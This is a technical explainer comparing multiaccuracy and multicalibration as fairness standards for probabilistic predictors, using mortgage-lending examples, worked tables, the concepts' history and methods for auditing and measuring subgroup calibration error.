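# Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration: Accurate Averages Versus Calibration in Every Subgroup

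## What do the two requirements ask of a predictor?

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are two standards for judging a model that outputs probabilities. Both apply to many groups of people or cases at once, and the groups may overlap. Multiaccuracy requires that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome there. Multicalibration requires a match within each group for every value the model outputs, so about 30 percent of the cases in a group that receive a prediction of 30 percent must turn out positive. Researchers in algorithmic fairness proposed both standards in 2017, although complexity theorists had been using one of them for years under a different name.

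### A lender and its applicants

Suppose a lender wants to know how likely each mortgage applicant is to repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to introduce both standards. The lender knows some features x of each applicant, such as income, employment and payment history. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. A predictor is a function p that turns the features into a probability p(x) that y will be 1.

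The benchmark for p is the true probability p*(x), which is the probability that y is 1 given the features x. It depends on which features the lender records, so a lender that knows only postcodes has a different p* from one that has full bank statements. In most applications nobody observes p*. The lender sees only whether each applicant repaid, and uses this to compute the residual, y − p(x). If the prediction is 0.8, the residual is 0.2 if the applicant repays and −0.8 if the applicant defaults. One residual provides very little information, so both standards concern averages of residuals, but they differ in which cases each average includes.

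The lender can group cases by prediction or by features. A level set contains all the cases that receive the same prediction v, or predictions in the same narrow bin. A subgroup contains cases that share some features, and the subgroup class C is the collection of subgroups on which the lender checks its predictor.

Checking only a few large groups can miss errors within them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a community whose members are, on average, poor and unlikely to repay loans. A learning algorithm that maximizes the lender's returns might concentrate on everyone else and give every member of this community the same low probability of repayment. If that probability equals the community's repayment rate, the predictions are correct on average for the community, but the lender turns away members who would almost certainly have repaid. Finding this error requires checking smaller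 groups within the community, such as members with steady jobs and little debt.

For this reason C is usually large. A common choice is every group that a simple rule can pick out, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. With 20 yes-or-no features, fixing the values of exactly four yields 77,520 groups, and each applicant belongs to 4,845 of them. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) notes that such a class covers intersections of race, gender and two other features, which need not be legally protected. C need not refer to protected attributes at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as a side benefit, since singling out groups by sensitive attributes can be illegal.

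However, the class cannot contain every subset of applicants, because that would force p to equal p* everywhere, which no one can achieve from a limited sample. Also, once the loan outcomes are known, an auditor can always assemble a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have missed a group it could have identified, or those people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore apply the requirements only to groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data at hand.

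### The definitions of 2017

The original definitions start with a single subgroup S and a tolerance α. A predictor is α-accurate in expectation on S if

|E[p(x) − p*(x)]| ≤ α, with x drawn at random from S.

Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in S to be within α of the average true probability in S. The gaps between predictions and true probabilities are averaged before the absolute value is taken, so overestimates for some applicants can cancel underestimates for others.

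Calibration on S applies a similar test to each level set. Write S_v for the members of S who receive prediction v. The predictor is α-calibrated on S if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of S, every value v satisfies

|v − E[p*(x)]| ≤ α, with x drawn at random from what remains of S_v.

In words: among the members of S who receive prediction v, the average true probability is within α of v.

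Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 probability of repayment for 600 of 1,000 self-employed applicants and 0.4 for the other 400. The average prediction is 0.7, so accuracy in expectation requires about 700 repayments, regardless of which applicants repay. Calibration requires about 540 repayments among the 600 and about 160 among the 400. If 480 and 220 repaid instead, the total would still be 700, so the model would be accurate in expectation, but it would not be calibrated because the repayment rates would be 0.8 and 0.55 instead of the predicted 0.9 and 0.4.

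Multicalibration allows some cases to be set aside because some level sets are tiny. In the version Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use for their algorithms, predictions fall into bins of width λ, and the test skips any bin that holds less than a fraction αλ of the subgroup. With α and λ both at 0.1, there are ten bins and the test skips those with under 1 percent of the subgroup, so it can never skip more than a tenth of the members in total. In the remaining bins, the test measures error relative to the size of the bin. This prevents a model from passing by scattering its predictions over thousands of distinct values so that no single level set contributes a noticeable error.

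The two standards extend these definitions to the whole class. A predictor is α-multi-AE (multi-accurate-in-expectation) on C if it is α-accurate in expectation on every S in C. It is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every S in C, which also makes it multi-AE with a tolerance of 2α. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) informally describes multicalibration as requiring that a score of v "means the same thing" whatever groups a person belongs to.

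These definitions refer to p*, which the lender cannot see. In practice the lender uses observed outcomes instead, which adds little error for large groups. If the outcomes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value) puts the repayment rate of 1,000 applicants within 4.3 percentage points of their average true probability, with at least 95 percent confidence. For a level set of 50 people, the bound is about 19 points.

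### The test-function form

Most later papers replace the set S with a test function c(x). For an ordinary subgroup, c(x) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. But c may take any value between −1 and 1, so it can also express partial membership or a rescaled quantity such as an applicant's debt. Multiaccuracy, the later name for multi-AE, becomes

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ τ for every c in C.

The formula requires the average of c times the residual, taken over the whole population, to be within τ of zero. If c marks a subgroup, only its members' residuals contribute to this average. If c is a rescaled quantity, the condition rules out errors that tend to rise or fall with that quantity. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) gives the intuition that the predictor's error should be approximately uncorrelated with each function in C. The formula can use y where the 2017 version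 had p*, because the average of y among cases with the same features is p*(x) by definition.

For multicalibration, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, give the form

E| E[c(x)(y − p(x)) | p(x)] | ≤ τ for every c in C.

In the multicalibration requirement, the inner expectation averages c times the residual over the cases that share a prediction. The absolute value removes the sign of that average, and the outer expectation averages the results across all predictions, weighting each prediction by the share of the population that receives it.

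The two formulas differ only in whether they take the absolute value before or after summing over level sets. Among the 1,000 self-employed applicants, if 480 of the 600 in one level set and 220 of the 400 in the other repay, the residuals add up to −60 and +60 respectively. Multiaccuracy sums these first, so they cancel and the error is 0. Multicalibration takes the absolute value of each first, so in a population of 10,000 each level set contributes 60/10,000 and the error is 0.012.

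When c(x) = 1 for everyone, the multicalibration formula becomes the expected calibration error (ECE) of the whole population, E| E[y | p(x)] − p(x) |, which is the average gap between prediction and outcome rate across level sets. A predictor that is multiaccurate on C and has a small ECE satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy. This intermediate standard requires calibration over the whole population but not within each subgroup.

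*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar-looking formula for multicalibration, E| c(x)(E[y | p(x)] − p(x)) | ≤ τ. Read literally, this is too weak. The term E[y | p(x)] is the outcome rate among everyone with that prediction, in or out of the subgroup, so any predictor that is calibrated overall passes for every c. Suppose 1,000 applicants receive a prediction of 0.7, half from a group that repays at a rate of 0.6 and half from a group that repays at 0.8. The overall rate is 0.7, so the shorter formula yields zero, although the prediction is wrong by 0.1 for each group. Keeping c inside the inner expectation, as in the October form above, detects the error.

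Dwork and colleagues describe both standards without this notation. For each applicant, a simulated outcome is generated by tossing a coin that lands on "repays" with probability p(x). An observer sees the applicant's group membership and an outcome, which may be real or simulated. Under multiaccuracy, the real and simulated pairs have nearly the same distribution. Under multicalibration, the distributions remain nearly the same when the observer also sees the prediction.

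### Two ways to count an error

The 2017 definitions and the later test-function form also differ in scale, which is easy to miss when comparing tolerances across papers. The 2017 definitions average the error over the members of S, while the test-function form averages over the whole population, with zeros for everyone outside S. The test-function error therefore equals the 2017 error multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. For a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of the population, an error of 0.5 under the 2017 definitions becomes 0.005 in the test-function form.

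With τ = 0.01, a lender could predict 0.9 for every member of that subgroup when only 40 percent of them repay, and still pass. To guarantee an error of at most α inside every subgroup whose share is at least γ, the lender has to set τ = αγ. For an error of at most 0.05 in subgroups as small as 1 percent, τ is 0.0005. The weights are even smaller under multicalibration, because each belongs to a single level set within a subgroup. A level set holding a tenth of a 1 percent subgroup has a weight of 0.001.

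Dividing by size treats small and large groups alike. Weighting by size works even for test functions that do not correspond to any set, and the weighted error can be estimated directly from a random sample of the population. The weights depend on which population the lender uses. Kim and colleagues note that the validation data could deliberately over-represent people who have faced discrimination. Raising the subgroup above from 1 to 10 percent of the data would make its error count as 0.05. They also write α for their population-weighted tolerance, so you can't tell from the letter alone which convention a paper follows.

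### Where the ideas came from

Calibration is the oldest part of the two requirements. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician Dawid, discusses weather forecasters who announce a probability of rain each day. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for other values. Dawid saw that calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain would pass.

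The same article describes a more general comparison, between the average forecast on almost any chosen set of days and the proportion of those days on which it rained. Calibration is the special case in which days are chosen by their forecasts. The choice may use anything known beforehand but not the day's own weather, since otherwise one could select only the dry days and make any forecaster look bad. This restriction serves much the same purpose as the later requirement that subgroups be identifiable in advance. But Dawid regarded calibration as a way to avoid talking about the "true" probability of rain on a given day, whereas the 2017 definitions use the true probability p* as their benchmark.

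Multiaccuracy has a separate origin in complexity theory. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), proved a theorem about replacing a complicated function g with a simpler one, h. For any g with values between 0 and 1 and any family F of test functions, there is an h, not much more complex than the tests, such that |E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every f in F. Replacing g with p*, h with the predictor p and F with C gives the multiaccuracy condition. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) starts from this correspondence, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had already described their result on multi-AE as a restatement of the 2009 proof.

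Trevisan and colleagues stress that h need not be close to g. It may be wrong on many inputs, provided the tests cannot separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low. Similarly, a multiaccurate lender may misjudge many individual applicants, as long as its overestimates and underestimates roughly balance in every group in C.

Kim and colleagues introduced the name multiaccuracy. They credited the idea to the 2017 paper and used it to build a method for auditing and correcting finished models. Most later work has kept the name.

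## How can a predictor meet one and fail the other?

Every multicalibrated predictor is also multiaccurate, but a multiaccurate predictor can be wrong at every value it outputs, in every group. This is possible because overestimates at one prediction can cancel underestimates at another under multiaccuracy, but not under multicalibration.

### From multicalibration to multiaccuracy

Take one test function c and a predictor with finitely many distinct predictions. The level sets divide up the population, so the average of c times the residual is a weighted sum over level sets:

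E[c(x)(y − p(x))] = Σ_v Pr[p(x) = v] · E[c(x)(y − p(x)) | p(x) = v].

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ Σ_v Pr[p(x) = v] · |E[c(x)(y − p(x)) | p(x) = v]|.

The left-hand side is the multiaccuracy error for c, and the right-hand side is the multicalibration error for c. So if multicalibration holds with tolerance τ, multiaccuracy holds with the same τ. The two errors are equal when no errors cancel across predictions, for example when a model underestimates a group's repayment rate at every prediction.

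Dwork and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their definitions, which measure how well an observer can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. An observer can always ignore the prediction, so hiding it cannot make the observer better at telling the two apart.

The 2017 definition gives a tolerance of 2α because it excludes up to a fraction α of the subgroup. Suppose α is 0.1 and the subgroup has 1,000 members. Predictions for the 900 who remain may be off by 0.1 on average, which adds 0.09 to the error for the whole subgroup. The definition doesn't limit the error for the other 100. If they all have a prediction of 1 and no chance of repaying, they add another 0.1, for a total of 0.19. In general the total is at most α(1 − α) + α, or just under 2α. The ECE form counts every level set, giving small ones small weights, so the tolerance stays at α.

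Multicalibration gives a weaker guarantee of multiaccuracy when the tolerance applies to each bin of predictions separately, as in the version that *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls full multicalibration. With ten bins and a tolerance of 0.01 in each, the errors can all have the same sign and add up to a multiaccuracy error of 0.1.

### Predictors that are right only on average

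The simplest example of a predictor that is multiaccurate but not multicalibrated comes from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Suppose each of 1,000 applicants has a true probability of repayment of 1/2, and a predictor assigns 0 to 500 of them and 1 to the other 500. The average prediction is 0.5 and about 500 applicants repay, so the predictor is accurate in expectation. But about 250 people repay in each half, so every prediction is off by 0.5. The predictor treats people with the same probability of repayment differently, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider arguably discriminatory. Dwork and colleagues shrink the example to two people and a class C that contains only the whole population. The multiaccuracy error is zero, yet multicalibration fails at every tolerance below 1/2.

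Such a predictor may still be multiaccurate after more groups are added to C. Suppose one coin toss per applicant determines whether the prediction is 0 or 1. In any large group chosen without knowledge of the tosses, the average prediction will be close to 1/2, the true average. If C contains all 77,520 groups defined by fixing the values of four of 20 yes-or-no features, and each group has at least 1,000 members, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with at least 95 percent probability, the average prediction in every group is within 8.6 percentage points of the true average.

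A predictor can also have the right population average while being wrong about everyone. If half the applicants are certain to repay and the other half are certain to default, a predictor of repayment that gives 0 to the first half and 1 to the second still averages one half, which is the true repayment rate. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) describes multiaccuracy as a weaker form of unbiasedness that does not involve the predictor's level sets. Checking either level set would reveal the error, since everyone with a prediction of 0 repays and everyone with a prediction of 1 defaults.

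The reversed predictor would fail if C contained a group made up mostly of people who repay. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a partly reversed predictor that is multiaccurate even when C contains every function that ignores one particular feature. The predictor uses that feature the wrong way round. Suppose applicants may have a steady job, savings and a guarantor, each independently with probability 1/2, and they repay exactly when they have at least two of the three. The predictor follows the same rule but counts a guarantor as missing when there is one and as present when there is none.

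C contains every group that can be defined by whether applicants have a job and whether they have savings. Applicants with both get a prediction of 1 and all repay, and applicants with neither get 0 and all default. Among those with exactly one, half have a guarantor. They get 0 and all repay, while the other half get 1 and all default. The average prediction is therefore exactly right in every group in C. But only half of all applicants with a prediction of 1 repay, and the same is true of those with a prediction of 0, so the prediction alone gives no information about who will repay.

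### A predictor that is also calibrated overall

A lender could detect that all of these predictors are miscalibrated by checking calibration over the whole population alone. The next predictor passes that check. It covers 400 people in two groups, A and B, and makes only two different predictions.

| Group | Prediction | People | Predicted positives | Actual positives | True rate | True rate minus prediction |
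|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| A | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 1 | +0.2 |

Each group has an average prediction of 0.5 and 100 positives among 200 people, so the predictor is multiaccurate on A and B with no error. It is also calibrated overall, since 40 of the 200 people with a prediction of 0.2 are positive (20 percent), as are 160 of the 200 with a prediction of 0.8 (80 percent). But within each group, both predictions are off by 0.2. They are too extreme in A and not extreme enough in B.

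In the test-function form, the multicalibration error for group A is 20/400 + 20/400 = 0.1. Dividing by A's share of the population, one half, gives a calibration error of 0.2 within A.

These errors can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a positive outcome means repaying a loan, which earns the lender 7 units, while a default costs it 3. Lending breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.3, so the lender approves everyone whose prediction is above 0.3. It turns down the 100 members of A with a prediction of 0.2, although 40 of them would have repaid. Lending to them would have earned 280 units and cost 180, so the lender gives up a net gain of 100.

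If a repaid loan earns 3 units and a default costs 7, the right threshold is 0.7. The lender now approves the 100 members of A with a prediction of 0.8. Only 60 of them repay, which earns 180 units, while the 40 defaults cost 280. At both thresholds, the lender makes mistakes only about members of A.

Group B's predictions cause mistakes only at thresholds below 0.2 or above 0.8. At 0.1, for example, the lender would approve 100 members of B who all default. At 0.5 every decision is right, so a lender that used only that threshold might never notice a problem.

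### The residual and its tests

Multiaccuracy, calibration and multicalibration can all be described in terms of orthogonality. Two functions are orthogonal when their product averages to zero over the population. With zero tolerance, multiaccuracy requires the residual to be orthogonal to every c(x) in C. As Casacuberta and colleagues point out, p and p* then have the same projection onto the space that C spans. This means that p agrees with the true probabilities on anything a weighted combination of the tests can measure, but may differ from them in any other way.

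Calibration requires the residual to be orthogonal to every function h(p(x)) of the prediction. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, express the ECE as the largest value of E[h(p(x))(y − p(x))] over all functions h that equal +1 or −1 at each prediction. To reach the largest value, set h to +1 where outcomes exceed the prediction on average and to −1 where they fall short, so that every level set contributes a positive amount. The same choice works when c is present:

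E| E[c(x)(y − p(x)) | p(x)] | = max over h of E[c(x)h(p(x))(y − p(x))].

Multicalibration therefore requires the residual to be orthogonal to every product c(x)h(p(x)). Setting h = 1 everywhere gives the multiaccuracy condition, which again shows that multicalibration implies multiaccuracy.

In the four-cell table, let c be +1 in group A and −1 in group B, and let h be +1 at a prediction of 0.2 and −1 at 0.8. The average residual in every cell is then 0.2 times c times h. It is orthogonal to c and to h, but it is a multiple of their product. Calibrated multiaccuracy, as Lu and colleagues define it, tests the residual against functions of the form c(x) and h(p(x)) separately, but not against their product, so it cannot detect this pattern.

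We can find the problem without testing every h. Gopalan and colleagues define a series of requirements between multiaccuracy and multicalibration by limiting which functions of the prediction may multiply c. Constants alone give multiaccuracy, polynomials of increasing degree give stricter requirements, and indicators of narrow bins give full multicalibration. The first step after multiaccuracy adds only the prediction itself as a multiplier. In the table, this test detects the error because it gives (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 20)/400 = −0.03 for group A.

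This additional test also limits overconfidence. If E[c(x)p(x)(y − p(x))] = 0 for a group, then E[c·p·p*] = E[c·p²], and expanding the square gives

E[c(p* − p)²] = E[c·p*²] − E[c·p²].

The left-hand side cannot be negative, so E[c·p²] is at most E[c·p*²]. Since multiaccuracy makes the averages equal, the predictions within the group cannot have a higher variance than the true probabilities. Group A violates this, because its predictions have a variance of 0.09, while the true probabilities have a variance of 0.01 if everyone in a cell has the same true probability.

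These conditions also differ in what an observer sees when trying to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine the observer as a medical board that examines patient files. The board sees the model's predictions for multicalibration but not for multiaccuracy. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) adds an observer who sees the prediction but not the person, which corresponds to calibration. In the four-cell table, an observer who sees only the group and the outcome can't tell real outcomes from simulated ones, and neither can one who sees only the prediction and the outcome. An observer who sees all three can, because members of B with a prediction of 0.2 never have a real positive outcome, although a fifth of their simulated outcomes are positive.

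### Why the larger class is harder to satisfy

Multicalibration on C is the same as multiaccuracy on the larger class of products c(x)h(p(x)), but this larger class depends on the predictor p. Correcting p changes its level sets and therefore the conditions it must satisfy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had to address this when learning from a limited sample, because each correction creates new level sets whose outcome rates the algorithm must estimate from the same data.

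For a fixed c, the multiaccuracy condition is linear in p, so the average of two multiaccurate predictors is also multiaccurate. But the average of two calibrated predictors can be uncalibrated. Suppose half the population has a true probability of 0 and the other half has a true probability of 1. Predicting the truth is calibrated, and so is predicting 0.5 for everyone. Their average predicts 0.25 for the first half, where the true rate is 0, and 0.75 for the second half, where it is 1, so both predictions are off by 0.25.

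How much harder the problem becomes depends on whether group membership can vary with the prediction. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) studies forecasts made one at a time against an adversary. Its main lower bound needs only three groups, but membership in them depends on the prediction as well as the features. If there is a small, fixed number of yes-or-no groups and membership depends only on the features, the forecaster can sort cases by the combination of groups they belong to and run a separate calibration procedure for each combination. This works because every group is a union of combinations. But k groups can produce up to 2^k combinations, so 20 overlapping groups could require more than a million procedures.

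With zero tolerance, multicalibration is equivalent to multiaccuracy on every level set, but the two can differ when the tolerance applies to an average over level sets. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* defines multicalibration as multiaccuracy on every level set above a minimum size. The 2023 paper by Dwork and colleagues gives an example of the difference. Suppose 10,000 people are arranged in 100 rows of 100, everyone in row k receives the prediction k/100, and the first k people in that row have positive outcomes. The predictor is perfectly calibrated overall. Let C contain 100 subgroups, where subgroup k consists of the k people with positive outcomes in row k.

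Each subgroup sits inside a single level set that holds 1 percent of the population, so its error in the test-function form is at most 0.0025, and the predictor is multicalibrated with that tolerance. But row 50 contains a subgroup of 50 people who all have positive outcomes and a prediction of 0.5, and every row except the last contains a similar error. Dwork and colleagues call a stronger requirement strict multicalibration. It rules out this pattern by taking the worst subgroup in each level set before averaging over level sets.

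### When the two requirements coincide

The two requirements are equivalent when C consists of disjoint subgroups and the predictor gives everyone in a subgroup the same probability, as when an insurer assigns one risk to each postcode. Each postcode then lies within a single level set, so errors from different level sets cannot cancel within it, and the multiaccuracy and multicalibration errors are equal. The equivalence can fail if C also includes a group that spans several postcodes, such as all drivers under 25, because overestimates of young drivers' risk in one postcode can cancel underestimates in another.

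Multiaccuracy and multicalibration also coincide, up to a change in tolerance, when C contains the intersection of each of its subgroups with each level set of the predictor. Adding the four cells of the table to C would make the predictor fail multiaccuracy, with an error of 20/400 = 0.05 in each cell. If the predictor has m distinct predictions and multiaccuracy holds with tolerance τ on each intersection, summing the errors gives a multicalibration error of at most mτ. If C contains the full products c(x)h(p(x)), the tolerance stays the same.

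If the predictor is a small decision tree, a small decision tree can also pick out each of its level sets, so a class of somewhat larger trees may contain all the necessary cuts even if no one planned it. But the same class may lack the cuts needed for another predictor, including a corrected version of the first.

### A subgroup hidden inside a calibrated group

A predictor can be calibrated on a group without being calibrated on its subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group S in which half the members, S', are certain to have a positive outcome and the rest are certain not to. A predictor that gives everyone in S a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated on S, but it is wrong by 1/2 for each member. It passes both multiaccuracy and multicalibration if C contains S but not S', and fails both if C contains S', because the average prediction in S' is 1/2 and the average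 outcome is 1.

Multiaccuracy on S and S' detects this error, while multicalibration on S alone does not, so a richer class can matter more than a stricter requirement. But if everyone in S has a true probability of 1/2 and the tosses split both S' and the rest of S evenly, multicalibration on S detects the coin-tossing predictor's error and multiaccuracy on S and S' does not.

An extreme case is a predictor that gives everyone the overall average, like Dawid's forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) puts this predictor's calibration error at about 1/√m when the average comes from a sample of m people, and notes that the predictor is generally not accurate. The paper therefore looks for a small collection of subgroups for which any predictor calibrated on all of them must be accurate.

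The choice of the class C also affects an example that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use to argue for multicalibration. In it, a genomics company predicts the risk of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They do not want the company to predict from ancestry alone, and argue that multicalibration would make it investigate both the Ashkenazi and the non-Ashkenazi population. But if C contained only those two populations, the company could satisfy multicalibration by giving each person the average rate for their population, which depends only on ancestry. To rule this out, C has to include smaller groups within each population, such as people with a particular genetic variant, and the company has to record the features that identify them.

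## How do you check whether a predictor meets each one?

An auditor is a learning algorithm that searches the residuals of labelled cases for a subgroup on which the predictor fails the requirement. One search over the whole population is enough to check multiaccuracy, but to check multicalibration the auditor must repeat the search within each level set, where it has far fewer cases.

### Auditing as a regression problem

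In the multiaccuracy audit defined by Kim and colleagues, the auditor fits a simple model h to the errors p(x) − y, then tests whether E[h(x)(p(x) − y)] exceeds α. If it does, the predictor fails on the test function h. The test needs no absolute value because h can be negative where the predictions are too low.

To see why regression finds violations, write r for the error p(x) − y. The squared error of h is

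E[(h − r)²] = E[r²] − 2E[h·r] + E[h²].

A model that always outputs zero predicts the errors r with a squared error of E[r²]. Any model h with a lower squared error must satisfy E[h·r] > E[h²]/2 ≥ 0, so h is positively correlated with the errors and reveals a violation.

The size of the violation depends on the scale of h. Suppose a decision tree isolates 2 percent of applicants for whom the predictions are 0.2 too high, and finds no error elsewhere. The tree outputs 0.2 for these applicants, so E[h·r] is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0008. If h is 1 for them instead, E[h·r] is 0.004, which is the subgroup's error in the test-function form. The auditor needs to choose the scale of h before comparing E[h·r] with α.

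The second step also needs fresh data. On the cases used for fitting, h partly matches the noise in the outcomes, so E[h·r] is positive even for the perfect predictor p*. With 3,000 cases and a tree of 32 leaves, noise alone can contribute about 0.0027, more than three times the 0.0008 in the example. On new cases, the expected result for p* is zero.

### Listing subgroups or searching for them

The simplest auditor checks every test function in C. A computer can easily check the 77,520 groups defined by four of 20 yes-or-no features, but with so many tests, the error in any one group must be larger to count as statistically significant. A subgroup that makes up 2 percent of 10,000 labelled cases has 200 members, so at outcome rates near 1/2 its average has a standard error of about 0.035. If this were the only subgroup checked, an error of 0.07, or two standard errors, would be significant.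 To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent across all 77,520 groups, the usual correction for multiple tests requires an error of about five standard errors, or 0.18.

The auditor can avoid most of this penalty by searching for a subgroup in one half of the data and testing only that subgroup on the other half. The subgroup then has 100 test cases, a standard error of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1. The benefit depends on the search finding the right subgroup.

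Searching also works when there are too many groups to check one by one. With 100 yes-or-no features, fixing the values of any four gives almost 63 million possible groups. Kim and colleagues search with two standard methods. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the features and penalizes large weights, and a decision tree of depth five picks out groups using up to five conditions each.

In the main experiment, the predictor classified faces as male or female. It was 98.4 percent accurate on test images similar to its training data, but on a more balanced set of faces it misclassified 39.8 percent of dark-skinned women and no light-skinned men. The auditor had 855 labelled faces from the balanced set and no information about skin colour. It used ridge regression to fit a version of the residual that gives extra weight to confident mistakes. The three highest-scoring test images were all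 of women. After one correction to the predictor, the highest-scoring images in the next audit were all of dark-skinned women. These few images are weak evidence, but they show how an audit can identify a group that nobody has labelled.

The features the auditor uses can also matter. Kim and colleagues got their best results with features from a separate network trained to reconstruct images. With the classifier's own second-to-last layer instead, the error for dark-skinned women after correction was 17.0 percent rather than 12.5 percent. They suggest that the classifier's layers may retain less information about attributes such as skin colour. On a second set of faces, the choice of features made little difference.

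### What a pass certifies

Passing an audit shows only that this auditor found no violation above α. If the auditor is guaranteed to find any violation in C, passing also shows that the predictor is multiaccurate on C. Ridge regression and ordinary decision trees don't have this guarantee for most rich classes.

Suppose half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have savings. The predictions are 0.2 too low for applicants with exactly one of the two and 0.2 too high for everyone else. Among applicants with a job the errors cancel, and the same happens among those with savings, so ridge regression on these two features doesn't detect them. A tree of depth two could represent the pattern, but most tree-fitting algorithms choose one split at a time, and neither feature looks useful as a first split. Checking the average error for every pair of conditions would reveal the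 problem.

A failed audit is easier to trust than a passed one, because once an auditor has produced h, anyone can confirm the violation by computing a single average on new cases.

### Searching inside each level set

The predictor in the four-cell example from the previous section passes a multiaccuracy audit, but the same search on only the 200 people with a prediction of 0.2 finds an error in each group. To audit for multicalibration, the auditor therefore has to search each level set separately.

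These searches may find a different subgroup in each level set, so they test what Dwork and colleagues call strict multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) calls the sum of the worst errors the swap multicalibration error. If the swap error is within the tolerance, the ordinary multicalibration error is too.

Dividing the data this way makes noise a much bigger problem. Suppose the 200 members of the 2 percent subgroup fall evenly into ten bins. With 20 cases and an outcome rate near 1/2, each bin has a standard error of about 0.11. The average absolute size of normally distributed noise is about 0.8 standard errors, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an apparent ECE of about 0.09. If the predictions range evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, the apparent ECE is about 0.07, because outcomes near 0 or 1 vary less. The noise does not cancel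 across bins because the ECE takes absolute values before averaging. Chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.03 between the subgroup's average prediction and its average outcome.

*ProbabilityBench* (2026) confirms this on artificial data with known true probabilities p*. With ten bins, even p* had a positive estimated multicalibration error at every sample size tested, though the estimates approached their correct values as the samples grew. A predictor that gave everyone the overall class frequency still scored much worse than logistic regression, so comparing models can be informative even when the error is overestimated.

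One way to allow for the noise is to simulate outcomes from the predictions many times and see how large the ECE usually is when the predictor is right. Another is to split the data in each bin, using the first half to determine whether the predictions look too high or too low and the second half to measure the gap in that direction. A perfect predictor then scores zero on average. If every bin is off by 0.2 and each half has ten cases per bin, the expected result is about 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.05. This is below the true error of 0.2 because the first half sometimes indicates the wrong direction, but it is large enough to detect.

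### Measures of multicalibration error

The most common measure is the ECE of the worst subgroup, often weighted by the subgroup's size. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses the weighted version to study how much data a learner needs. But there are several alternatives to the ECE. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, describe many of them with one formula, the largest value of

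|E[c(x)w(p(x))(y − p(x))]|

over subgroups c in C and weighting functions w of the prediction. Different choices of w give different measures. The table applies five measures to group A from the four-cell example, where both predictions are off by 0.2 in opposite directions.

| Measure within group A | How it combines the residuals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Gives every prediction the same weight | 0 |
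| ECE | Chooses a sign, +1 or −1, for each prediction | 0.2 |
| Worst bin | Counts only the bin with the largest total | 0.1 |
| Smooth calibration error | Uses weights from −1 to 1 that change no faster than the prediction | 0.06 |
| Kuiper statistic | Finds the largest total over any range of predictions | 0.1 |

The ECE can change sharply when predictions barely change, and smooth measures avoid this. Suppose half of a group is certain to have a positive outcome and the other half is certain not to. A prediction of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated on this group. If the predictions change to 0.501 for the first half and 0.499 for the second, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Binning only helps if both values fall in the same bin, so the result depends on where the bin edges are. The smooth calibration error is only 0.0005, because the weights for such similar predictions must be almost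 equal. Kernel measures, which compare pairs of cases and give more weight to pairs with similar predictions, have a similar effect.

The Kuiper statistic measures calibration without bins. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) sorts a subgroup's members by prediction and keeps a running total of their residuals, divided by the size of the subgroup. The statistic, D, is the highest value of this total minus the lowest. But D can miss errors that alternate in direction. If the predictions in ten equal bins are alternately 0.2 too high and 0.2 too low, the ECE is 0.2 but D is only 0.02.

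Guy and colleagues, who work at Meta, also adjust for the noise in each subgroup. Under perfect calibration, the standard deviation of the final running total for a subgroup of n people is

σ = √(Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))) / n.

One metric divides each subgroup's D by its σ, multiplies by the σ of the whole population and takes the largest result. If the predictions are distributed similarly in every group, this scaling multiplies D by about the square root of the subgroup's share of the population. For a 2 percent subgroup, the factor is about 0.14, compared with 0.02 when weighting by size.

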